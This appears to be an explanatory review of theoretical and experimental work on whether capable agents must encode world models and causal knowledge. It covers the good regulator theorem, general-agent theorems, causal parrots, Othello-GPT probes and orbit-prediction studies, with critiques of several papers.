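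That function can be trivial. A window blind that never opens keeps a room equally dark in all weather. The room's brightness therefore has zero entropy, and the blind's position is a constant function of the weather, so the blind meets the theorem's definition of a model of the weather. A heater that brings the room to 60°C every day also counts as a perfect regulator, because the theorem defines success as constancy, regardless of comfort. Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, adds that the proof assumes the regulator sees the system's state directly. Much of what people ordinarily call modelling is working out that state from incomplete evidence.

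Wentworth also offers a repair, in which the agent receives information in two rounds and has to decide what to remember from the first. The second round determines which of many games it will play. If the games are varied enough, any difference in what the first round implies about the system will matter in at least one of them. The least the agent can remember and still play optimally is the probability of each state of the system, given the first-round evidence. This result depends on limiting the agent's memory, since an agent with unlimited storage could keep the raw data.

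*A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) keeps the original claim but uses a weaker definition of a model. Whenever an agent can hold a situation within acceptable limits, an observer can interpret it as having beliefs about its environment that it updates from its sensors. The blind fits this account too, because an observer can interpret it as always believing that the weather could be anything. This explains how Brooks's side can build machines that work without any apparent model. But it also means that having a model, in this sense, doesn't distinguish an agent that understands its surroundings from a blind.

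### A theorem about many goals

In 2025 Richens, Abel, Bellot and Everitt proved a stronger result. Like Wentworth's repair, it draws on the idea that an agent needs to know a lot if it might have to do many things.

People use "world model" for video generators, learned simulators and systems that predict actions and observations together, according to Zhu (2026) in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*. In the theorem, a world model is a set of estimates of the environment's *transition probabilities*, with a known limit on the error. A transition probability, P, is the fixed probability that the environment moves from state s to state s′ when the agent takes action a. The environment has finitely many states, and the agent sees the current state at each step. The proof also assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other, and that its policy is deterministic.

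A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, or a choice between several such sequences. In one of the paper's examples, a maintenance robot must either repair a machine through a fixed series of actions or find an engineer and report the fault. The better option depends on how likely each step is to work.

Suppose an agent can handle every goal with up to n steps, and achieves each with at least (1 − δ) times the best possible probability. The failure rate δ is thus relative to the best agent, which may itself fail often. The theorem states that the agent's policy determines an estimate of every transition probability, with an error of at most

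√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

Handling longer goals can make up for a high failure rate. For P = 0.5, a perfect agent with goals of up to 101 steps encodes the probability to within about 0.07. An agent that handles goals of up to 10,001 steps, but succeeds only half as often as the best agent could, encodes it to within 0.01. If the second agent succeeded only 1% as often as the best, its error limit would be about 0.07, the same as the perfect agent's.

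For rare events, however, the error can exceed the probability itself. If P is 0.001, the perfect agent with 101-step goals may be off by 0.0045, more than four times the true value. An agent can therefore meet the standard while treating a rare accident as impossible.

### How either-or goals reveal the probabilities

A robot stands in front of a stiff door that opens on some pushes and not on others. An experimenter gives it a goal that it can meet in either of two ways. It can press a green button, then push the door ten times and have it open *at most* r times, or it can press a red button, then push the door ten times and have it open *more than* r times. After pressing a button, the robot can only keep pushing the door, so its chance of success depends on whether it chose the more likely option. If the door opens on 70% of pushes, the chances of success are as follows.

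| r | Door opens at most r times | Door opens more than r times | Better button |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.85 | red |
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.65 | red |
| 7 | 0.62 | 0.38 | green |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.15 | green |

An optimal robot switches to green when r reaches 7. An observer who has never seen the door can infer from this that it opens with a probability between about 0.65 and 0.74. If the robot has to push 100 times and switches at r = 70, the range narrows to 0.694–0.704. The outsider in the earlier guessing game used much the same method, varying the chance of an intervention until the agent changed its guess.

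The table also shows why long goals compensate for failures. A deterministic robot with δ = 0.5 may choose the worse button whenever that button's chance of success is at least half that of the better one. With ten pushes, the robot could switch one step early or late. With 100 pushes, it could switch two steps early or late, which is a much smaller share of the total.

Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) object in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* that these goals feel unnatural, and that an agent could be very good at household chores without ever betting on how often a door will open. Asking an agent to bet on a frequency is also close to asking it for the probability outright, so the premise may again already contain the conclusion. Richens, Abel and colleagues reply that the proof needs only a small set of simple goals, and that many other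 sets would probably work.

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, supports that reply using goals that offer a choice between only two streaks. Suppose an event has a probability of 0.2. Seven misses in a row are slightly more likely than one success (0.8⁷ = 0.21), but eight in a row are less likely (0.8⁸ = 0.17). If an agent prefers seven misses to one success, and one success to eight misses, its choices reveal that the probability lies between about 0.19 and 0.20. The error with such goals shrinks in proportion to (log n)/n, faster than the 1/√n of the original theorem. This strengthens the claim because it requires less of the agent and yields a more accurate model, although the goals are still bets on frequencies.

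These goals also require the robot to choose a button before it has touched the door. A robot built on Brooks's principles would push the door a few times before deciding, so it would need no stored knowledge of how stiff the door was. The theorem rules out an agent that succeeds at long goals on its first attempt without the relevant information, but not one that finds things out as it goes. Richens, Abel and colleagues conclude that agents will need to learn as they act in environments too complex to model beforehand.

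Harwood and colleagues point out that Brooks was also objecting to representations that engineers design and build in. His objection is compatible with a model that is implicit in a policy. Like the robustness theorems, the 2025 theorem is about the information a policy encodes, whether or not the agent uses that information as a model.

### A small experiment and a short-sighted agent

Richens, Abel and colleagues tested a simplified version of their method on randomly generated environments with 20 states and 5 actions, so the method had to recover 2,000 transition probabilities. They trained agents on records of random behaviour. Agents trained on longer records could handle longer goals, and the model recovered from their choices was more accurate. The model's average error fell roughly as 1/√n, where n was the longest goal at which an agent's average failure rate stayed within 4%.

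At every goal length, each of these agents failed completely at some goals. The theorem therefore guarantees nothing about them, since it requires the failure rate to hold for each goal separately. The method still worked, which is encouraging because real agents also fail at some goals. But the test environment had only 20 states, all fully visible, so it was much simpler than a kitchen or the internet.

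The paper's second theorem shows that an agent whose goal covers only the next step can be optimal without encoding any bounds on transition probabilities. For example, a robot that has one push to open either of two doors only has to identify which door is more likely to open. It makes the same choice whether the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.8 or 0.2 and 0.1.

This is consistent with the 2024 result, in which an agent's guesses about a single variable revealed a whole causal model. The environment in that guessing game kept changing, and each change turned the same question into a new problem. In a fixed environment, the variety has to come from the goals, and one-step goals don't provide enough.

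### The pump and the pressure

An agent with many goals must encode a model that predicts the results of its own actions, so the model can be used to answer questions at the level of intervention. *What Capable Agents Must Know*, by Aran Nayebi, states that this requires choosing an action to be equivalent, at least approximately, to do(action). But the model need not specify how variables affect one another within a single time step.

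Suppose an agent operates a control panel with a button and a lever, and can see whether a pump is running and whether the pressure is high. If it presses the button, there is a 0.8 probability that one step later the pump is running and the pressure is high, and a 0.2 probability that neither is true. If it pulls the lever, the pump stays off and the pressure is high with probability 0.3.

Two kinds of wiring fit these facts. In the first, the button starts the pump and the pump raises the pressure. In the second, the button opens a valve that raises the pressure, and a sensor responds by starting the pump. The lever raises the pressure directly in both, and in the second it also switches off the sensor. Both kinds of wiring give the same transition probabilities, so an agent that knows these probabilities can plan for any goal about the pump and the pressure without knowing which wiring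 it has.

Then somebody removes the pump.

| Chance of high pressure | Button | Lever |
|---|---|---|
| Before, with either wiring | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Pump removed, if the pump drives the pressure | 0 | 0.3 |
| Pump removed, if the pressure drives the pump | 0.8 | 0.3 |

The agent can't tell from its model which control to use now. It loses 0.3 by pressing the button if the pump was driving the pressure, and 0.5 by pulling the lever if the pressure was driving the pump. The agent has a world model but not a causal one, which would predict correctly after a mechanism had changed.

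Richens, Abel and colleagues use this kind of ambiguity to compare their theorem with the one from 2024. An agent can pursue every goal optimally in a fixed environment without knowing whether X causes Y or Y causes X within a time step, but it needs to know this if it has to cope with interventions on X and Y. Adapting to changed environments therefore requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in an unchanged one. They suggest that different abilities may correspond to different amounts of causal knowledge, which would give agents a counterpart to Pearl's levels, but they leave open exactly how much an agent with many goals must have.

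The gap depends partly on how often the agent observes, and is widest when causes act faster than the agent can observe them. If the agent checked the panel often enough to see whether the pump started before or after the pressure rose, the order would be evidence against one kind of wiring.

Nayebi shows that even exact transition probabilities generally don't determine counterfactuals (what would have happened under another action), just as the hospital's recovery rates didn't. The exception is an environment without chance, where each action in each state has one possible result.

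### Agents that choose at random or cannot see everything

The 2025 proof assumes a deterministic agent, but many modern learning methods produce policies that choose partly at random. Cifuentes extends the theorem to such agents if their failure rate is below one half. This limit is needed because an agent that flips a coin on an either-or goal picks the better option half the time. It therefore always succeeds at least half as often as the best agent, even though its choices reveal nothing about the environment.

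The extension covers more agents but gives a weaker guarantee about each. For P = 0.5 and goals that involve 100 tries, the limit on the error is about 0.07 at a failure rate of zero, 0.09 at 0.2 and 0.18 at 0.49. At 0.5 there is no limit. The earlier figure of 0.01 for an agent with δ = 0.5 depends on the agent being deterministic, because one that randomises could have the same failure rate and know nothing about the door.

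Cifuentes also drops the assumption that the agent can see the state of its environment. Surprisingly, the theorem holds even for a robot that sees nothing. Because the goal has no deadline, the robot can choose its button and then move at random until it has pushed the door often enough. It may achieve the goal without finding out. Its only real decision is which button to choose, and to choose well it must encode how often the door opens.

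The extension works because the goals still refer to the true state of the door. If they referred only to what the robot can observe, a blind robot could be optimal and know nothing, as Cifuentes acknowledges. A time limit might also make the result false. The extension therefore strengthens the result in theory, but it depends on judging an agent by facts it can't see, and it doesn't explain how such an agent could have learned them.

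### Average success and memory

Nayebi's selection theorems, which require a low failure rate only on average over a set of goals, also allow the agent to choose at random. In a fully visible environment, one version of the limit on the average error in the recovered transition probabilities is

1.73/√n + 1.5 δ̄,

plus a term that shrinks as 1/n, where n is the number of tries and δ̄ is the average failure rate. With 10,000 tries and an average failure rate of 2%, this comes to about 0.05.

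The easier premise supports only a weaker conclusion. In the 2025 theorem, long enough goals make the error arbitrarily small for any failure rate below 1. Here the second term stays the same however long the goals are. An agent could know nothing about one transition in fifty and still keep its average failure rate at 2%, so the theorem can't guarantee that the agent knows any particular transition.

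When part of the environment is hidden, Nayebi states the goals in terms of what the agent will observe, which avoids the oddity in Cifuentes's version. The agent bets on whether a series of actions will lead to a particular observation. If it does well on average, it must usually be right about the bets that aren't close to even. The bets don't reveal the probabilities, because the agent makes the same bet whether the probability is 0.6 or 0.9.

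To recover an agent's predictions, Nayebi has it choose between betting on an observation and entering a lottery with known odds. With ten lotteries, whose chances of winning run from 0.05 to 0.95 in steps of 0.1, a perfect agent's choices determine the observation's probability to within 0.05. This method recovers predictions about observations, and different hidden mechanisms could produce the same predictions.

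Another of the theorems concerns memory. Suppose a robot stands in one of two identical-looking corridors. In the first, turning left leads to the charging station with probability 0.9, and in the second with probability 0.1. A robot that remembers how it got there can bet correctly in both and win 90% of the time. A robot that has only its current view must bet the same way in both, and no policy can make up for the missing memory. If it always bets on the charging station, for example, it wins 90% of the time in the first corridor and 10% in the second. This is a problem for the most literal reading of Brooks's slogan, because looking again doesn't help the robot work out which corridor it is in.

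The same reasoning applies if a mechanism has changed without altering what the agent currently sees. An agent with a low failure rate must have recorded the change in memory if it reverses the best bet. All these conclusions apply only to distinctions the goals test. If no goal depends on which corridor the robot is in, a low failure rate doesn't show whether it can tell the corridors apart.

### How much a single goal requires

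Harwood and colleagues consider the opposite case, asking what an agent must encode to pursue just one goal. They assume that the agent sees the full state and follows the best deterministic, memoryless policy for some reward that depends on the state. An observer initially considers every possible environment equally likely, then learns the agent's policy. If n is now the number of states and m the number of actions, the observer gains exactly n log₂ m bits of information about the environment. This holds for any reward that differs between at least two states, and for several ways of adding up rewards over time.

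The proof uses a symmetry between policies. If one policy is best in an environment, swapping the effects of actions in the states where it differs from another policy produces an environment in which that other policy is best. Each of the mⁿ policies is therefore best in an equal share of environments, so learning which one is best narrows the possible environments by a factor of mⁿ.

For an environment with 20 states and 5 actions, as in the experiment above, this comes to about 46 bits. Such an environment has 1,900 independent transition probabilities, so a single optimal policy provides about one fortieth of a bit for each. Harwood and colleagues assume much less about the agent's range than the 2025 theorem does, and their result is correspondingly weaker. It gives an amount of information but no guarantee about any one probability.

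That also explains how their result fits with the theorem about short-sighted agents. An agent that optimizes only for the next step provides the same 46 bits, as long as it could start in any state. It encodes which action is best in each state, and a ranking of actions can be informative without limiting any single probability.

Harwood and colleagues have not yet extended the result to agents that are good but not optimal, choose at random or have a memory. The figure also assumes that the observer has no prior reason to favour one action over another. If doing nothing is usually the best policy in the environments the observer considers likely, the observer will learn very little from finding that the agent does nothing. The observer can learn at most 46 bits from any deterministic policy of this kind, because there are only 5²⁰ such policies. A second goal can add at most another 46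 bits, and it adds none if the same policy is always best for both goals.

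## Whether mechanisms can be learned from passive data

The theorems about robustness and about many goals concern what a capable agent must know, and they leave open how it could have found out. An agent that can experiment has an obvious way to do so. Language models, however, get most of their training from *passive learning*, which means learning from recorded data without choosing any of the actions that produced it. A common sceptical argument holds that such models cannot know what causes what:

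- Observations do not determine causes.
- Language models learn from observations.
- Therefore, a language model that answers a causal question correctly is only repeating a causal statement from its training data.

The causal hierarchy theorem supports the claim about observations if the learner makes no causal assumptions. The claim about language models is much easier to dispute. The premises also don't establish the conclusion, since a model that has read many causal statements might combine them into new ones.

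### Causal parrots

The best-known version of the argument is in *Causal Parrots* (Zečević, Willig and colleagues, 2023). The paper starts from an apparent loophole in the theorem, which is that the observations might themselves contain the causal assumptions a learner needs. For example, a learner could measure altitude and temperature in many places and try to infer from the numbers that altitude affects temperature, or it could read an encyclopedia article that explains the effect. The article and the measurements both result from the same physical facts, but a learner that reads the article doesn't have to infer the effect.

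Zečević and colleagues also use the example that countries that eat more chocolate have more Nobel laureates per head, probably because wealth increases both. In a simplified version, half of all countries are rich. Half of the rich countries eat a lot of chocolate, half have many laureates, and the two are independent. Poor countries have neither. Half of the countries that eat a lot of chocolate then have many laureates, compared with a quarter of all countries. Making every country eat a lot of chocolate would leave the share at a quarter. A learner couldn't work this out from the figures on chocolate and laureates alone, but could if it also observed a drawing of the causal graph. Zečević and colleagues call a model that generates such drawings or sentences a *meta SCM*, because its observable variables describe the causal relations in another SCM.

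Zečević and colleagues conjecture that a language model answers a causal question correctly only when it has seen the fact in training and when giving that answer minimises its training error. Such a model is a "causal parrot", which repeats its sources' mistakes as well as their correct claims. They acknowledge that a proof would require tracing the causal facts in the training data and showing that they are the answers that best satisfy the training objective, which is close to impossible. Their experiments test only how well models answer causal questions.

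Some of the results look like parroting. When the researchers changed the word "cause" in a question to "causality", GPT-3 produced a significantly different causal graph. They also built a system that answered each question by finding the most similar statement in a large collection of true causal claims and reversed, false ones. The system did better when the collection contained a relevant fact, but it once matched a question about driving style and fuel to the reversed claim that a lack of fuel causes driving.

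Other results are harder to explain this way. The researchers asked whether one thing causes another through a chain of causes, and some questions used invented words such as "Quab" and "Blaong". GPT-4 correctly answered all six questions that used only invented words. No training text could have stated what a quab causes. GPT-4 may have learned from text that causes form chains, but applying a general rule to a new case is more than repeating a fact. People do much the same with what they read, so if this counts as parroting, much of their reasoning does too.

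Zečević and colleagues suggest that understanding means learning from measurements, not reading about the results. That standard seems too strict. Most doctors know what drugs do because they read about the trials, and testimony counts as evidence under the working definition of grounded agency. It matters more whether a model can use what it has read in situations its sources do not describe.

### Experiments recorded in text

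*Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2023) disputes the premise that language models learn only from observations. A paper about a drug trial reports what happened when researchers assigned the drug at random, and these results are still experimental data when somebody else reads them. The internet contains many such reports, including scientific articles and posts by programmers who changed one line of code and describe what happened to the bug.

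Suppose a model reads the hospital's records and also a report on patients who got the drug by lottery. The report gives an estimate of P(recovery | do(drug)), and the causal hierarchy theorem does not prevent a passive learner from using it. Zečević and colleagues describe the same loophole. Both groups accept that text contains information about interventions, but they disagree about what a model can do with it.

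Using that information is not trivial, because the model has to recognise which figures come from experiments and which sources are reliable. The internet also contains many confident causal claims based only on correlations.

Many language models no longer learn only passively. In 2023, Lampinen and colleagues noted that some models already used tools or were trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback, and they expected such active training to produce more robust causal strategies. Developers now also use reinforcement learning to train language agents on tasks such as programming, where an agent runs its code and sees the result. This gives the agent information about interventions, but only on things it can manipulate. An agent might learn from its own experiments what a changed line does to a program, while everything it knows about heart drugs still comes from text. The sceptic's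 premise that language models learn only passively is therefore false as a general claim about current language agents. It is still roughly true of how they learn about many subjects, although the text they learn from also reports experiments.

### Learning how to experiment

Lampinen and colleagues also reply that even a learner that has been entirely passive so far could have learned how to discover causes. It may not know what causes what in a new situation, but if it is allowed to intervene, it can run experiments to find out. They compare this to learning to be a scientist from a textbook about earlier experiments.

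The simplest test uses five variables, A to E, linked by a causal graph. The graph, the strengths of its links and the amount of noise change in every round. For the first five steps, the agent can set variables to values of its choice and see how the others respond. It is then told to make a particular variable as large as possible.

The agent learned this task by imitating recordings of an expert program. The expert sets each variable once, infers the structure from the results, and then chooses the best intervention for the goal. In all the recordings, D never affected E, even indirectly, though a common cause could make them correlated. Lampinen and colleagues then tested the agent on graphs where E depended mostly on D. In some of these, setting D was the best way to raise E, which had never been true in training. The network had separate inputs and outputs for each variable, so it had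 no built-in assumption that what it learned about A and B would also apply to D and E.

The agent achieved close to the highest possible reward. Because simpler strategies could also do fairly well, the researchers compared its choices in the goal phase with four of them:

- Repeat whichever experiment gave the goal variable its highest value.
- Repeat the experiment that changed the goal variable most, with the sign reversed if the change was downwards.
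- Choose according to each variable's correlation with the goal variable.
- Choose according to the same correlation after controlling for all the other variables.

The agent's choices matched the expert's significantly more often than they matched any of these strategies. As expected from the causal hierarchy theorem, observing the variables was not enough, and the agent also had to experiment during the test. It had learned a procedure from the recordings and used its own interventions to learn about each new graph.

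The result counts against the parrot account, at least for this kind of network. The agent could not have been repeating a fact about D and E, since the only fact about them in its training data was that D does not affect E. An earlier paper by Willig and others had argued that we could not expect this kind of causal ability to generalise.

Imitation worked here, unlike in the prize game, because the expert's choices depended on experimental results that the imitator also saw, not on hidden facts. Copying those choices therefore did not lead to self-delusion. This condition limits the result, because much human writing comes from people who already knew the answer and did not record how they found it.

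A second experiment used ten variables, only five of which mattered in any round, and the agent received a signal identifying those five. It learned to set each relevant variable once and leave the others alone, even for combinations that had not appeared in training.

### What explanations add

A harder set of tasks used images of objects that differed in colour, shape and texture. In each round, the agent earned a reward for picking the object that was unique in one of these features, but it wasn't told which feature mattered. In the first three trials, it had a magic wand that could change an object's features. For example, it could give one object a unique shape, pick that object up and see whether a reward followed. In the final trial, it had no wand, and each object was unique in a different feature.

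During training, the agents also had to predict short written explanations, such as that the hidden feature was shape and this object was the only square one. Without the explanations, the agents learned less readily and generalised less well. In another version, the rewarded object was unique in colour, shape and texture at once, so the recordings did not show which feature mattered. Agents that had learned to predict explanations about shape later chose by shape, and the same was true for colour and texture.

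The explanations worked because they supplied a causal assumption that the recorded actions and rewards could not provide. A language model's training data contain many such explanations. An explanation that names the wrong feature would presumably lead an agent to generalise wrongly just as reliably.

Lampinen and colleagues also turned the task into text and gave it to Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind language model with 70 billion parameters, trained only to predict text. The important feature was always one of two in the prompt's four worked examples, and was a third in the test. The model generalised to the new feature only if the examples included explanations or written reasoning, and most reliably when they included both. The researchers had selected the examples for how well they worked on the two familiar features, so the result shows what the model could do with a good prompt, not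 how it would usually behave.

The paper describes other limits. The causal graphs were small and had no cycles, few experiments were possible, and the agent had exactly one input and one output for each variable. In the real world, an agent would also have to identify the variables, a difficulty Cohen described for robots. The paper also stresses that active learning is often more effective and that confounding remains a problem for passive learners, as it is for medical researchers.

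### An Othello board inside a network

These experiments judge an agent by its choices. Researchers can also look inside a trained network for a model of whatever produced its data. The classic example is the Othello network that Richens and Everitt cite. In Othello, two players place black and white discs on a board of 64 squares, and each move flips the opposing discs that it traps in a line. For *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a small version of the GPT language model on 20 million games. The training data listed only the squares played in each game, without stating the rules or that there was a board.

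The network, called Othello-GPT, learned to continue a game with a legal move. Its top choice was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. Memorisation doesn't explain this, because the error rate on ordinary games was still only 0.02% when the researchers chose one of the four possible opening moves and removed every game that began with it from the training data.

Li and colleagues tested whether the network kept track of the board by training *probes*, small classifiers that predict the state of each square from the network's internal activity. Probes on the best layer were wrong for 1.7% of squares. Similar probes on an untrained network were wrong for about 26%, so the low error rate was not due to the probes alone.

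A probe shows that the information is present but not that the network uses it. The researchers therefore changed the internal activity until the probe's reading of one square changed, for example from a white disc to a black one, and checked which moves the network now predicted. Later layers partly undid the change, so they repeated the edit in each of the last few layers. They counted illegal moves that the network predicted and legal moves that it missed on the edited board as errors. The average was 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 without the edit. On boards that could never arise in a real game, where the network could not have memorised what to do, the average was 0.06 instead of 2.59.

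Later studies support the finding. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) reported that the same network represents the board in a simple linear form, where Li and colleagues had found only a more complicated one. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) trained seven language models on Othello and concluded that all of them had learned the layout of the board. A simple form matters because a powerful probe might compute much of the layout itself instead of reading it from the network. For this reason, *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) proposes that a network contains a world model only if a simple function, such as a linear one, can extract it from the internal state.

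The edits are good evidence for the third condition of grounded agency, that choices depend on the representation. The evidence for the first condition is weaker, because the board is a state, not a mechanism. *General agents contain world models* makes a similar distinction between a representation of the current state and a model that predicts what each action will do. The difference is fairly small in Othello, because the network receives only moves and so needs some equivalent of the flipping rule to represent which discs are on the board.

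Othello is also an unusually easy case for a passive learner. The 20 million games consisted of random legal moves, and the moves completely determine the board. The data therefore resemble the records of a randomised experiment with no hidden confounders, unlike hospital records.

### Whether the edits are circular

Li and colleagues used the same probe to define the network's representation of the board and to guide their edits, which raises the objection that their argument is circular. To interpret the experiment, one has to assume that the edit changed the represented colour of one square and nothing else that matters. The reasoning is circular if the main evidence for this assumption is that the predicted moves changed as they should, because the assumption is needed to interpret that result.

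*What is causal about causal models and representations?* (2025) proves that any interpretation of which actions count as interventions is circular if it meets four appealing requirements. Suppose that researchers believe coffee causes bad sleep and bad sleep causes headaches, and that they count an action as an intervention on coffee only if its results match their model's prediction for do(coffee). No experiment could then refute the model, because an action with the wrong results would not count as an intervention. Under such an interpretation, no experiment could refute any causal Bayesian network that fits the observations. The paper also describes five non-circular interpretations, which lead to predictions that could turn out false.

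The Othello experiment is only partly open to this objection. The rules of the game determine which moves are legal on the edited board, independently of the probe. The prediction could have failed if the network had continued with the old moves or with nonsense. However, the researchers reported results for edits that started at the layer where the edits worked best, so the exact error counts are somewhat favourable.

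But the test does not rule out that the edits push the network directly towards certain moves, or that they also change other things. A stronger test would fix the edit in advance and check its effect on something that was not used to find or tune it. If the network has a general representation of the board, an edit to one square should also affect how it answers a different question, such as which player has more discs.

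### Orbits without gravity

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) use new tasks, though without edits. They reason that someone who understands a system can learn new facts about it from very few examples, because the understanding rules out most of the possible answers. They therefore *fine-tune* a trained network (train it further) on a small dataset for a new task, then look at what it predicts for the remaining cases.

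The main example comes from the history of astronomy. Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which was enough to predict their positions very accurately. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravity that also applied to many other problems. Under this law, the force between a planet and its sun is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are their masses and r is the distance between them.

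Vafa and colleagues trained a network with 109 million parameters on the recorded positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted new orbits almost perfectly. Even 100 steps ahead, its squared error was about a thousandth of the error from assuming the planet stays where it is.

The researchers then fine-tuned the network to predict the force on each planet. Its predictions were poor on orbits from our solar system, even with 1% of the true forces as examples. In a larger test, they used a program that searches for a formula to fit a set of numbers, and it found a different, meaningless law for each of five samples of solar systems. The force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)) in one sample and to sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) in another. A simple method that received the true masses and positions recovered Newton's law every time.

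That comparison is a little unfair to the network, because a planet's mass has almost no effect on its orbit around a much heavier sun. The recordings therefore contain very little information about that mass, which is one of the quantities in the formula. Vafa and colleagues partly allowed for this by including two true force values from each test system in the fine-tuning data, which left only the distance to vary within a system. In a separate experiment, they used pairs of bodies with similar masses, and the recovered law was still wrong, with the force proportional to m₁/eʳ.

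The researchers also ran a small test of three general language models from 2025: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received 450 positions along an orbit, with force values for ten of them, and had to fill in the rest. Most of the results were poor, even though Newton's law was certainly in the models' training data. However, the prompt did not identify the numbers as forces, so the models failed to recognise that the law applied, which is different from not having learned it.

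The study also casts some doubt on how general the Othello representation is. Vafa and colleagues gave random labels to Othello boards and fine-tuned networks on 100 examples. A network that organised games by their boards should give the same label to two games that had reached the same board. A network of the same type as Othello-GPT did this no better than one that had never seen Othello, and it was worse at telling different boards apart, especially when the boards allowed the same next moves. Networks fine-tuned to reconstruct the whole board often produced a wrong board that still had exactly the right set of legal moves.

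Yet training on Othello did help with meaningful new tasks. After fine-tuning to identify which colour had more discs, the network already trained on Othello was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for the one without that training. The two kinds of evidence are compatible if the network mainly keeps what it needs to predict legal moves. That includes a lot of information about the board, but not necessarily in a form the network can use for a new task after only a few examples.

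### How the network sees the orbit

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, blame the failure in the orbit study partly on the format of the data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate word, so at the start of training, neighbouring bins were no more alike to the network than distant ones. Liu and colleagues found that the trained network had only partly learned which bins were close together, which left it little chance of finding a law that depends on distance.

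They gave a new network ordinary numbers instead, and added noise to the inputs during training so that small errors would not build up. With the last 100 positions as input, the network predicted well, and probes could read the shape of the planet's ellipse from its internal activity almost perfectly, but the force was less clearly represented. With only the last two positions, probes could read the force almost perfectly and the ellipse less well. The researchers call the first network Keplerian and the second Newtonian.

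This shows that a passive learner can come to represent a force, but the researchers supplied an important part of the answer. They chose a window of two because they knew that Newton's laws require only the current position and the one before it. With so little to go on, the network has few alternatives. If Δt is the time between observations, then approximately

next position = 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt².

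A network that predicts the next position accurately therefore has to compute something equivalent to the acceleration, which is the force divided by the planet's mass.

The probes do not show that the "Newtonian" network could apply its knowledge to a new situation. The sun had the same mass in all of its training orbits. If that mass suddenly doubled, the network could not detect the change from two positions and would presumably go on computing the old force. The Keplerian network would at first continue the old ellipse. So neither network has a causal world model of the solar system.

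The network with the longer window also predicted better over long periods, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. Training a network to predict may teach it a good summary of the usual results rather than the mechanism, even where a simple mechanism exists.

### Telling similar graphs apart

*Why LLMs Fail at Causal Discovery and How Interventional Agents Escape* (Roy and Parbhoo, 2026) makes a much broader negative claim, arguing that neither fine-tuning nor prompting can teach a language model of any size to separate causal graphs that produce similar data. In the paper's task, the model reads which variables are correlated and which are independent, then must decide whether a causal claim holds in every graph that fits this description.

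Their theorem treats the model as a scoring rule that gives weights to a fixed set of features. If the features of a right and a wrong answer are nearly the same, their scores can differ by at most

B × κ × √(2δ),

where B limits the size of the weights, κ limits the size of the features, and δ measures how different the two sets of features are. If B × κ is 1, then the scores can differ by 0.2 when δ is 0.02 and by only 0.02 when δ is 0.0002. A description of d variables contains about d² statements, and the texts for two similar graphs might differ in only a few words. Roy and Parbhoo conclude that δ shrinks in proportion to 1/d² and that large graphs become impossible to separate.

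The features are fixed only under *lazy training*, an idealised condition in which training barely changes how the network represents its inputs. Real fine-tuning can change these representations, and Roy and Parbhoo cite research showing that networks must leave the lazy regime to learn new ones. So their theorem shows at most that lazy training is not enough. The proof also requires the two sets of features to be equal in overall size, a condition missing from the theorem's statement. Without it, δ can be zero while the scores still differ.

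The theorem is not specific to causation and would apply equally to two long contracts that differ only in the word "not". A small difference in scores can also be enough, since the right answer only has to score higher than the wrong one. The paper itself reports fine-tuned models that score above 90 out of 100 on graphs with up to six variables, although such models often fail when the variables are renamed.

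The paper's main example of two similar graphs is a chain, V₁ → V₂ → V₃, and a fork, V₁ ← V₂ → V₃. These graphs are Markov equivalent, although Roy and Parbhoo write that they are not. Both imply that V₁ and V₃ are independent once V₂ is known, just as the coffee and headache graphs implied the same independence as each other. Their descriptions are therefore identical, and no learner could use them to tell the graphs apart. The two graphs also require the same answer, not opposite answers as the paper claims, because the task asks what holds in *every* graph that fits the description. The correct response to "V₁ causes V₂" is no in both cases, since the fork always fits the description.

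A better example would compare the chain with the graph V₁ → V₂ ← V₃, where two arrows meet. In that graph, V₁ and V₃ are independent until V₂ is known, so its description differs from the chain's. The theorem could apply to such a pair if training were lazy, but the difficulty would be noticing a small difference in a long text.

Roy and Parbhoo's remedy is to leave the final decision to a separate program. A language model first proposes up to eight causal graphs. The program then sends the same model the question that would best distinguish between them, always of the form "Does this variable change if we set that one?" The program assumes that each answer is right 90% of the time and updates the probability of each graph by Bayes' rule. If two graphs start out equally likely, one answer in favour of either graph raises that graph's probability to 90%, and another answer in its favour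 raises it to nearly 99%.

These questions, which Roy and Parbhoo call interventions, don't set any variable. The language model still has only the list of correlations. If the list fits both the chain and the fork, it doesn't determine whether changing V₁ would affect V₂, so the model can only guess. The program treats that guess as the result of an experiment and becomes more confident with every repetition. This resembles the imitator's self-delusion in the prize game.

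The paper replies that the answers are as informative as real experiments if the model is usually right. But this assumes most of what the paper needs to show. Background knowledge could justify the assumption for familiar variables such as smoking and cancer, but the variables in this test are meaningless letters.

The proof that the method finds the right graph also has a gap. With eight graphs and answers that are 99% reliable, the formula gives a probability of at least 92% of finding the right graph after a single question. But a yes-or-no answer can only divide the eight graphs into two groups, so this would hold only if the right graph were the only one that predicted the answer received.

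The method raises scores considerably on the smaller graphs compared with asking the same models directly, plausibly because it makes the model write down explicit graphs that a program can check step by step. The evidence from larger graphs, with up to 24 variables, is weak because every causal claim in that test is false. A program that always answered no would score 100%, while the method's best average accuracy is 86%.

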